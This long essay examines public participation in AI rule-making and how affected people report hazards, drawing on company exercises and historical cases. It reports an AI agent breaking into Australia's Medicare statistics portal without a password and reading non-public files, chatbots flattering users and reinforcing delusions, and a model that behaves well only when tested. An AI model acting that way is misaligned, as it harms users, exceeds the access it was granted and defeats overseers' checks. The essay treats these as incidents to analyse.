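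The survey covered 1,002 American adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't supply data on race. People who had never heard of generative AI were excluded because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter might therefore have excluded the warehouse worker in the hypothetical welfare office, even though software affects her every October.

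Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything that training couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

To select from these statements, the researchers analysed the voting patterns and found two opinion groups among the participants. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and set a cut-off of 0.723. Suppose that one group has 700 members and the other 300. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has the support of about three-quarters of the participants, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 and fails. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group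 and 85 per cent in the other scores 0.765 and passes. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, whereas Huang and colleagues say the score helps to protect against that. The score can protect a large minority that votes together, because such a group can block a statement. But if 5 per cent of each of two opinion groups reject a rule and everyone else accepts it, the rule scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and passes easily, even if those 5 per cent are the only people it would hurt.

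About half of the concepts in the public's constitution and Anthropic's were the same. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, easily understood answers and adapting to people with disabilities, while Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, though the differences were fairly small. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

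The participants were collaborating in Delgado's sense when they wrote the rules, but Anthropic and its partner decided everything else, including which rules to keep and what to do with the model. The exercise changed a product slightly. In its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic credits this research as the source of a new principle in Claude's constitution that encourages respect for disability rights.

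### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each participant looked at five to twenty requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices, in their native language if they preferred. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec.

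A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political and sexual content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may be too high, because the model had learned from human preferences as well as from the document, as OpenAI acknowledges.

OpenAI had a reasoning model look for patterns in the disagreements and draft changes to the text. Separately, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes. The researcher noticed from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the model missed this. The company then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that the new wording matched what they had meant.

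This was consultation, a lower mode of participation than the one Bergman and colleagues used, yet it changed a rulebook that applies to a very large number of users. Delgado's scale therefore measures how much control participants have, not how much effect they have. OpenAI also limited that effect in advance. It explains that it is less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stands in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so participants had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to keep humanity in control of AI.

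### A survey of imagined harms

Mun, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 295 people in the United States for *Particip-AI* (2024) through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. They recruited equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups. The median respondent took 25 minutes and earned about $4, at a rate of $9.67 an hour.

Respondents read about an imaginary technology much like today's chatbots and a stronger version that might exist in five to ten years. They listed possible uses and chose the one they expected to change most. Then they described what could happen if somebody misused the technology for that purpose, if it worked badly, and if nobody ever built it.

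When respondents considered misuse, 35 per cent described social or psychological harms such as manipulation and misinformation, 33 per cent described economic harms, and about 6 per cent mentioned human extinction. When they considered the technology working badly, they most often described economic harm, followed by physical harm. Even so, 83 per cent thought developers should go ahead with the use the respondents had chosen. Their answers depended more on how bad it would be to go without the technology than on the harm it might do.

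Mun and colleagues compared the harms the public named with a list that experts had published in 2023, and some themes matched. The public added distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress, while the experts paid more attention to environmental harm and to the workers who prepare the data. However, the questionnaire asked how each use would affect "individuals", which gave respondents little reason to mention carbon emissions.

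The way the answers were classified is another weak point. Three researchers worked out the categories from about a quarter of the responses, and the language model GPT-4 sorted the rest. Its classifications matched the researchers' only moderately on some questions. If a respondent described a harm unlike any in that first quarter, the model could easily have put it in the closest existing category.

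Mun and colleagues asked people whether the technology should be built at all, a decision that the projects in Delgado's review never left to their participants. But no developer had agreed to act on the answers, so Mun's study was also consultation.

### People who say that a chatbot harmed them

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of damage to mental health. The Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, collected the reports through a form on its website and removed names and other direct identifiers before sharing them with the researchers. Some reports came from the people harmed and others from their relatives, partners or friends. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report.

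The reports often described delusional beliefs, a chatbot that seemed to confirm them, and very heavy use, followed by serious trouble with work, relationships and health. Because people chose whether to write in, the figures can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. A report alone also can't establish that the chatbot caused it. The second-hand accounts are valuable because someone with a delusion may not think anything has gone wrong.

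The individuals here supplied evidence, which is close to consultation, but the support group was a collaborator because it ran the form and decided what information to pass on. None of the participant groups in the company exercises had an organisation of its own like this.

Clinicians have a different vocabulary for the same events. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), by psychiatric researchers, two of whom had seen similar cases in British clinics, proposes the term "bidirectional belief amplification" for the way a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other. A sister filling in the form might write "it kept telling him he was right". The clinical term is more useful to a designer, because it suggests looking at long conversations instead of single answers. The sister's sentence is easier to write, and it also shows that she was watching, which the term leaves out. According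 to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), the public may lack the vocabulary to report AI harms. The people who wrote to the Human Line Project, however, could leave the classifying to trained readers.

Affected people are sometimes less worried than researchers. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), participants with experience of depression were highly enthusiastic about using chatbots to manage it. The researchers, however, warned that insurers might use the chatbots against people with depression, or that employers might count chatbot use against job candidates.

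Researchers have also consulted the general public. For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), they held two online dialogues with representative samples of Americans about how chatbots should handle mental health. Participants submitted more than 1,000 statements. The researchers used a model to predict how people would have voted on statements they hadn't seen, then used the results to write objectives for the chatbot. This kind of consultation can show what most Americans would accept, but a representative sample will contain very few people who have been through what the Human Line Project's correspondents describe.

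### What lay people and experts each leave out

Social media provides a much larger supply of complaints. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collected harms from Reddit posts and compared them with expert lists. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of risks from published research, treats privacy as one category, but the posts revealed four kinds of privacy harm, each of which would need a different repair. Some people were grieving because a company had discontinued their AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in any of the expert lists the paper reviewed.

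The posts rarely mentioned environmental damage or the concentration of power. The researchers point out that it is hard to trace harms on that scale from one's own life to a particular product. For example, a person would notice her companion app shutting down, but she wouldn't know which data centre raised her electricity bill.

This method falls outside Delgado's scale because the people who wrote the posts weren't taking part in anything. It lets researchers hear from people who have no say and find harms they hadn't thought to ask about.

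Experts also differ among themselves. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers mention in their model documentation, the risks that researchers list, and the harms in a database of real incidents. Malicious use accounts for 4 per cent of the risks developers mention, 17 per cent of those researchers list and more than 22 per cent of the recorded harms. Fraud and fake images may be more likely to be reported than, say, a badly worded answer, which could explain some of the gap. But developers are probably still overlooking some malicious uses.

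A theoretical result suggests that omissions are worse than they look. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report a talk at Stanford by Dylan Hadfield-Mennell of MIT, based on a proof he wrote with Simon Zhuang. The proof shows that, under mild assumptions, a system that optimises only some of the things a person cares about will eventually make that person much worse off, because it takes resources from the things it leaves out. Hadfield-Mennell pointed out that the proof also holds when the things matter to different people.

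Suppose the welfare office has 100 hours of staff time a week and uses software to divide it between processing claims and answering the telephone. The software's only target is the number of claims processed. The telephone gets 20 hours at first, then 10, and finally none, because every hour spent on calls reduces that number, and claimants lose a service they had. Members of the audience replied that the proof assumes the things people care about are independent, which may not be true of real systems. If unanswered calls led to mistakes that took hours to correct, keeping the telephone staffed could increase the number of claims processed.

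### Work without pay

Most objections to these exercises come from researchers who want affected people to have more power. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data, correct a chatbot or click on a rating take part in AI as workers, often without pay or even knowing it. Abeba Birhane and colleagues noted in *Power to the People?* (2022) that there was no clear consensus on minimum standards for judging a participatory exercise.

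*Envisioning Communities* (2021) recommends paying participants and building long-term relationships with them, because participation without these can become exploitative. These are good recommendations, and some researchers have acted on the first. Bergman and colleagues paid nearly eight times as much per hour as Mun and colleagues. But even at 150 dollars a head, a focus group that improves a company's chatbot is cheap market research if the participants' own communities never notice a difference. None of the exercises described here is reported to have involved a long-term relationship with its participants, though the Human Line Project may well have one with its members.

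### Consultation without power

Developers ran or helped to run three of the exercises, and in each case they chose the questions and kept the final decision. At the Stanford workshop, audience members asked whether such an exercise could make a chatbot's rules democratically legitimate, and whether advocacy groups should have been there. The speakers from Google DeepMind shared some of the doubt about whether private companies should lead such processes. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, finds that community advocacy groups are notably missing from much of the field's work.

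Developers can reply that they did change their rules, and that an open process gives outsiders a way to hold them to account. OpenAI published its participants' answers, so a critic can look for a complaint that many shared and ask why the Model Spec ignores it. Delgado and colleagues also caution that ownership by participants isn't necessarily the right goal for every project, and it's hard to see how it would work for a chatbot with a thousand participants.

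The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because citizens can do more with a country's constitution than help to write it. They can sue under it, campaign to amend it or break the law in protest. People at the workshop asked what the equivalent would be for a chatbot's constitution. A participant whose rule Anthropic adopted can complain that Claude breaks it only through the feedback channels open to everyone.

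### Unrepresentative groups

Each sample leaves people out. OpenAI's sample excluded people who couldn't read English, Prolific's respondents are more comfortable with technology than most people, and 44 people can't represent all American women and three ethnic minorities.

Experts are unrepresentative too, and a panel of volunteer experts has no better claim to represent the public than a focus group does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 specialists, of whom 68 per cent were men and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. The researchers warn that volunteers for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other experts.

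A better reply is that the sample should depend on the purpose. To find hazards, an analyst needs people who have met them, and a single warehouse worker who knows about the thirteenth payday is enough to put it on the list. But asking only her would be the wrong way to decide how much money the city should spend on preventing wrongful refusals. The focus groups suit the search for hazards because Bergman and colleagues deliberately chose people whom chatbots are likely to offend. The public constitution is better suited to choosing rules for everyone.

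### One model for everybody

People in many countries use the same chatbot, and participants in the American exercises can't speak for users in Kenya or Indonesia. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued at the Stanford workshop that only global participation can make AI safer, because a few powerful companies and states decide what counts as a risk. Even with unlimited money, different groups would ask for incompatible things.

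*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a test for health chatbots based on data collected in the community. Community members and medical experts helped write the criteria for judging answers. This work counts as collaboration on Delgado's scale. A clinic could use such a test to reject a chatbot that does well elsewhere, without needing the rest of the world to agree. OpenAI suggests that it might one day offer several sets of defaults to reflect different values. Bergman and colleagues also raise the possibility of localised models, but ask how small the localities should be.

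Local rules can also conflict with rights. Bergman and colleagues found such tensions when they had legal and human rights specialists review the focus groups' rules. They conclude that developers may sometimes have to defer to such specialists, even though this makes the process less participatory.

Some of the researchers at Stanford thought people were entering the process too late, because a developer adds rules only after the model has learned from an enormous amount of text. Huang and colleagues can reply that changing only the constitution reduced the bias they measured. But their participants had no say in what the model learned from or whether it should be trained at all.

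### Whether more voices would help

Brigitte Nerlich, who writes about science and language at the University of Nottingham, raises the objection most relevant to a shared language. In *Public engagement with AI* (2025), she describes listening to a webinar on including more diverse voices while reading posts by AI researchers that she couldn't follow. Lay people hear "alignment" and think of AI that is good or safe in a general sense, while researchers often mean particular technical problems, such as a system that finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. She thinks neither side is wrong, but doubts that inviting more people will close the gap.

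As with the hazard log, people can find much of what goes wrong without knowing how a model works. Focus group participants could see that the answer about the scholarship was bad, and the participants who ranked OpenAI's answers were judging the finished product. The method fails with hazards that don't show in the answers. If a model behaved well only when it was being tested, even a large group of careful participants would rank its answers highly.

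## Case histories of affected people and the hazards they reported

The people in those workshops and surveys answered other people's questions. Affected people also report hazards without being asked, to officials, doctors, companies and courts. What happened to those reports helps show whether a shared language would have made a difference. Two of the best-documented cases are older than today's AI.

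### Caesium on the Cumbrian fells

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the fells of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and other upland areas, and said the ban would last about three weeks.

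That forecast rested on a reasonable calculation. Lambs lose about half of the caesium in their bodies every 12 days (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). A Cumbrian sample in May had measured 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. After 21 days the same meat should have measured about 450.

But this works only if the lamb stops eating caesium. The scientists had relied on research into lowland clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of new grass. The fells have acid, peaty soil, where plants go on absorbing caesium, so the lambs kept eating it. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended only in June 2012.

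The sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on long interviews with the farmers, who knew sheep and grass but not the chemistry of peat. Officials advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pasture for longer, and one farmer said the grass there would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another official suggested imported fodder such as straw, which the farmers said no sheep would look at. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots on the fellside to test whether a mineral called bentonite would keep caesium out of the animals. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open land would lose condition behind a fence and spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

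Any scientist could understand the farmers' warnings, such as that a fenced sheep gets thin. In Wynne's account, the scientists didn't recognise the farmers' knowledge as expertise because the farmers had learned it from their parents and had no documents to prove it. When the farmers later claimed compensation, officials wanted dates, proofs and signatures.

Some ecologists had the right scientific vocabulary but apparently fared no better. They told Wynne that they had known how long the contamination would last and had warned the government, but that its advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. The ecologists gave this account after the event, and Wynne calls the question of who knew what extremely complex.

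The farmers' main complaint about the scientists' language was that it sounded too certain. They could see how uncertain the measurements were. One farmer watched an official test his flock by holding a counter against each animal's backside. Thirteen or fourteen sheep failed, but when the official tested them again, only three did.

Relations improved slowly. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. The farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute who lived nearby and admitted what they didn't know, but they never trusted the central government. In 1997 scientists from the National Radiological Protection Board asked farmers and others about alternatives to the restrictions, such as giving sheep a slow-release dose of Prussian Blue, which reduces how much caesium they absorb. Farmers or other groups rejected many of the options, partly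 because the options might spoil upland lamb's reputation as a natural product, so the restrictions stayed.

The restrictions ended after the Food Standards Agency began assessing the radiation dose a person would get from eating the meat, instead of how much caesium the meat contained. The average dose for the people most exposed was less than 0.09 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. Farmers and their unions had kept asking how long the restrictions would last, and they discussed the new figures at a workshop, but the argument that ended the restrictions came from radiation specialists.

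Nisbet, who worked on the 1997 consultation, describes the outcome as a success for what she calls co-expertise, though the process took 26 years. She puts the number of farms under the original restrictions at about 9,000, while Wynne puts it at just over 4,000.

### What the farmers suspected about Sellafield

Many of the farmers also thought the scientists had named the wrong source. Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant, stands on the coast below the fells, and the farms that stayed under restriction formed a crescent around it. One farmer had noticed that steam from the cooling towers hit the hills just where the readings were highest. Older people remembered 1957, when a reactor on the site caught fire and the authorities kept much of what happened secret. Farmers asked the ministry for pre-Chernobyl measurements of the fells. The ministry referred them to a document that contained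 only later figures, and then to data for the coastal strip.

The scientists answered with what they called a fingerprint, the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio shows roughly how old the material is. It was about two to one in fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in typical material from Sellafield. For at least a year, scientists told public meetings that the fingerprint showed Sellafield was not the source. Later they admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

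Both sides had therefore claimed too much. The farmers who said that none of the contamination came from Russia were wrong about half of it. The farmer who came closest thought that the plant had been contaminating the hills since it opened and that "Chernobyl has gone on top of it". Even his theory is only partly supported, because Wynne doesn't say how much of the other half came from the plant and how much from weapons tests.

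Hardly any farmers said this in public, and they wouldn't admit it to journalists. Some had relatives and neighbours who worked at the plant. Wynne remarks that an ordinary attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows".

### Illness that people blame on phone masts

The farmers' suspicion was partly right, but other communities have reported a hazard that researchers looked for and could not find. Since the 1980s, some people have suffered headaches, burning skin and exhaustion near computer screens, mobile phones and phone masts, and have blamed the electromagnetic fields. They have formed support groups in several countries and campaigned against masts.

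Researchers can test this claim directly by seating volunteers near a real or dummy transmitter, without telling them which it is, and asking how they feel or whether they think it is on. In 2005 James Rubin and colleagues at King's College London reviewed 31 experiments of this kind, with 725 people who considered themselves sensitive. In 24 of them, the researchers found no evidence of sensitivity to the fields. Of the other seven, two gave a different result when the same teams repeated them, three looked like statistical artefacts, and two contradicted each other.

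The World Health Organization accepts that the symptoms are real and can be disabling, but finds no scientific basis for linking them to the fields. These reports claimed that people were ill and that the masts were the cause, and only the first claim has held up. Removing the masts would probably not have cured anyone. The hazard log for the invented city's patrols should record a resident's account of what happened to her separately from her theory about why, so that nobody dismisses the account because the theory is wrong.

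Technical language didn't help these people to be right. They called their condition "electromagnetic hypersensitivity", a medical-sounding name that a 2004 World Health Organization workshop proposed replacing because it assumes the cause.

### AIDS activists and the fifty-page glossary

In the 1980s, Americans with AIDS wanted to join trials of experimental drugs because they had few other treatments. Researchers wanted clean data, so they excluded people who had taken certain drugs before and sometimes threatened to expel those who took other medicines during the trial. Terry Sutton risked going blind from a viral infection, and the rules kept him out of a trial because he had already tried another drug for the infection. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton told a gay newspaper in 1989, shortly before he died.

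AIDS activists knew that patients were lying to get into trials and breaking the rules once they were in, and that some trials couldn't recruit enough people. The researchers' protocols didn't account for these problems, and rules meant to keep the data clean were making the data less reliable. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines how activists persuaded researchers to take this seriously.

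The activists began by learning the technical language. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film, and was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP, a protest group. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein was handed a foot-high stack of papers on one drug and had to read it about ten times before it made sense. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first lecture to his research group was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington a sophisticated contributor. Lein went to meetings with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, and found that researchers would reluctantly deal with her concerns once she showed that she knew the subject.

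The activists had other advantages besides vocabulary:

- They had numbers. More than a thousand people protested at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and again at the National Institutes of Health in 1990.
- They had something the researchers needed, because a trial fails if patients refuse to enrol or ignore the protocol.
- They had allies. Alvan Feinstein, a professor at Yale, had already distinguished in 1983 between "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients, and "pragmatic" ones, which accept the mess of ordinary medicine. The activists took the pragmatic side of an existing argument among experts.
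- They could show that what was fair was also good science. Early trials had consisted largely of middle-class white men, and including women, drug users and ethnic minorities gave more people a chance of treatment and produced results that applied to more patients.

Researchers widened the entry criteria for AIDS drug trials and allowed patients to take other medicines. Activists became full voting members of the committees that oversaw the trials, and they helped get the definition of AIDS changed to include conditions that affect women.

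Learning the language also changed the activists. Several leading activists later moved towards the fastidious view because they wanted firm data, and others accused them of losing touch with the people they spoke for. Epstein borrows a description of the New York group as split between "lay expert" activists and "lay lay" ones. Another activist, who went on to medical school, said of her role, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

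Epstein also notes that most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men from communities with money, organisations and doctors of their own. The claimants at the invented welfare office have less bargaining power, because refusing to apply for benefits only saves the city money, whereas AIDS patients could put pressure on researchers by refusing to join a trial.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

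Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority's benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which applications staff should check by hand. The model was trained on earlier applications and gave each new one a score. Amnesty International investigated the system in 2021 and found that officials received high-scoring files without any explanation of the score.

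In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the model's indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It ruled that the office did not need this information to score applications and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the office still held second-nationality records for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

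Parents who came under suspicion could have to repay far more than the amount in doubt. A parent who had received 12,000 euros, for example, could have to return all of it if she couldn't prove that she had paid 200 euros of her own share. The country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who went to court with good arguments could still lose.

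In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose allowance the office had stopped during a fraud investigation of a single childminding agency. The families had told the office that they had used and paid for the childcare. The Ombudsman criticised the office for stopping the money without sufficient grounds and for leaving objections unanswered for far too long, and he recommended compensation. These families had come under suspicion because of the agency they used, not because of a risk score, so a fairer model would not have protected them.

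Sandra Palmen, one of the office's own legal advisers, had already given the same warning. She wrote in a memo in March 2017 that the office had acted wrongly towards these parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. The figure of more than 26,000 wrongly accused families dates from around then. By 2025, the compensation scheme had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

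Dobbe analyzes the scandal using the four conditions of his process model. The office could act, since it made decisions based on the scores. Its observations were illegitimate because the inputs included characteristics it should not have used. It had no model of how a wrong accusation affects a family, and its goals included no safeguards. He describes the case as a "sheer lack of a process model".

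His reading fits the software well and explains why nobody set a limit on how much damage a mistake could do, but it makes the office seem more ignorant than it was. By the summer of 2017 its managers had the parents' objections, a memo from their own lawyer and a report from the ombudsman. An analyst could have drawn each of these as a feedback arrow in the control structure, but the managers carried on despite the feedback.

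Dobbe discusses the scandal straight after another Dutch case that is easily confused with it, the System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI was a legal instrument that let government bodies combine their data to produce risk profiles for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It had its own legislation and was not the model that scored childcare claims. A group of civil society organisations and a trade union challenged it, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Among other things, the court found that the legislation gave no information about which objective facts could justify a conclusion of higher risk.

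The organisations won without having to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular family. They objected to what the government might do with secret profiles, and human rights law has terms for that hazard. The parents in the childcare scandal could show concrete losses, but for years the law favoured the office.

### Families who say that a chatbot did harm

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and within days users were complaining that it flattered them and agreed with everything. The company withdrew the update. It later explained that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because its measurements and a trial with users looked good. It had no test for flattery at the time.

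Other complaints were much graver. Researchers have collected reports of delusions that developed during long conversations with chatbots, and some bereaved parents have gone to court. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son took his own life in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case and decided that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design. This ruling let Garcia use established product liability law. Her lawyers put her complaint into legal terms, so she did not have to learn them herself. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was to blame.

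In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. The same day, the company wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later. In court it denied responsibility and blamed the user, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use. In September 2025 parents testified to a Senate committee, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions. The following month California passed a law requiring operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

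OpenAI then published an estimate that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate relies on the company's own detection methods and does not show whether the chatbot caused the symptoms. Many of these people would have been ill anyway. Families could describe one conversation in detail, but neither they nor support groups could count similar cases across all users, as the company could.

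Together, these reports had more effect on companies than most of the workshops did, but the families whom companies and lawmakers listened to most had already lost a child. It is also unclear how much the changes reduce harm. For example, parental controls do not help an adult with delusions, who may be using the chatbot because nobody else agrees with him.

### An email to a public inbox

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. People covered by Medicare couldn't have reported the breach because they had no way of knowing about it. The agency that ran the portal had no way of knowing either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of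 documents tabled in parliament, which show how slowly news of the breach spread.

| Date in Australia | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June, early morning | The agent enters the portal, and nobody at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notices |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public |
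| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 14 September | The agency's head of information security alerts other technology executives |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the weakness in the portal is real |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute find out |
| Late September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

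Some accounts, such as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), date the breach to 18 June, which was the date in the United States. By the Australian dates, OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and 29 days after its security team had recorded the incident. Nobody opened the email for another day and a half.

The email said plainly that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password and had used it to read files, but it described this as a "security vulnerability". That term refers to a weakness in the agency's server, and a minister would have wanted to know that a foreign company's software had broken in. Anyone sorting a public inbox sees many reports of weaknesses, most of which probably come from strangers hoping to be helpful. Once government staff knew about the breach, they also worried that OpenAI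 might announce it before they were ready.

On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear. The chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said nobody had contacted a minister because staff were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

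Kwon's answer is the best evidence in these cases for Dobbe's worry about separate professional worlds. Security engineers wrote to other security engineers, as they would about any server flaw, and the message reached the right specialists but nobody responsible for the public. A common vocabulary might have helped a little, but a rule about whom to tell and by when, requiring only a telephone number and a deadline, would have helped more.

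Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify people even when it had only partial information, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had previously said nothing until it was sure. The Cumbrian farmers had wanted similar openness from government scientists, who, unlike OpenAI, spoke early but wouldn't admit what they didn't know.

In November a rapid government review made 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within set times, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on the BBC. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* describes a plan for a new regulator that could enforce "rapid" disclosure with significant penalties. Parliament has yet to pass these proposals.

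### Vocabulary, access or standing

The people who reported these hazards might lack words the listener understood, they might have no way to reach anyone who could act, or the listener might not consider them credible.

| Case | Words | Access | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbrian farmers | Plain and sufficient | They met officials often but couldn't get the records they asked for | Scientists didn't treat them as experts on sheep |
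| AIDS activists | A real obstacle until they learned the terms | Protests and control over enrolment opened the door | Rose once they could discuss virology |
| Dutch parents | Plain and sufficient | They could object and go to court, with little effect | The office already suspected them of fraud |
| Families and chatbots | Lawyers supplied the legal terms | Courts and the Senate provided it | High for bereaved parents, and probably lower for users with delusions |
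| Medicare portal | OpenAI's email was clear but used a specialist's label | The affected public knew nothing, and the email went to a general inbox | Not tested, since no affected person made a report |

Vocabulary was the main obstacle only for the AIDS activists, and even there, learning it seems to have helped partly by showing that they belonged in the discussion. They reported that patients cheat on trials with unattractive rules, which they could have said in plain English on the first day. Learning the researchers' terms made the researchers feel obliged to answer. If this is generally how it works, a shared language helps affected people mostly by raising their standing, and it helps people with free time and a good education more than it helps a warehouse worker with two children.

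These famous cases probably understate how much vocabulary matters, though, because sociologists, ombudsmen and courts find the people who managed to make themselves understood. Someone who couldn't explain what was wrong, or who gave up at the first form, would have left nothing for a researcher to study.

Palmen's memo is the strongest evidence here that better communication may not be enough. She knew the legal terms, her job was to advise the office from within, and her managers understood her. If they had accepted the memo, they would have had to pay compensation and admit that the office had wronged people it had been calling frauds.
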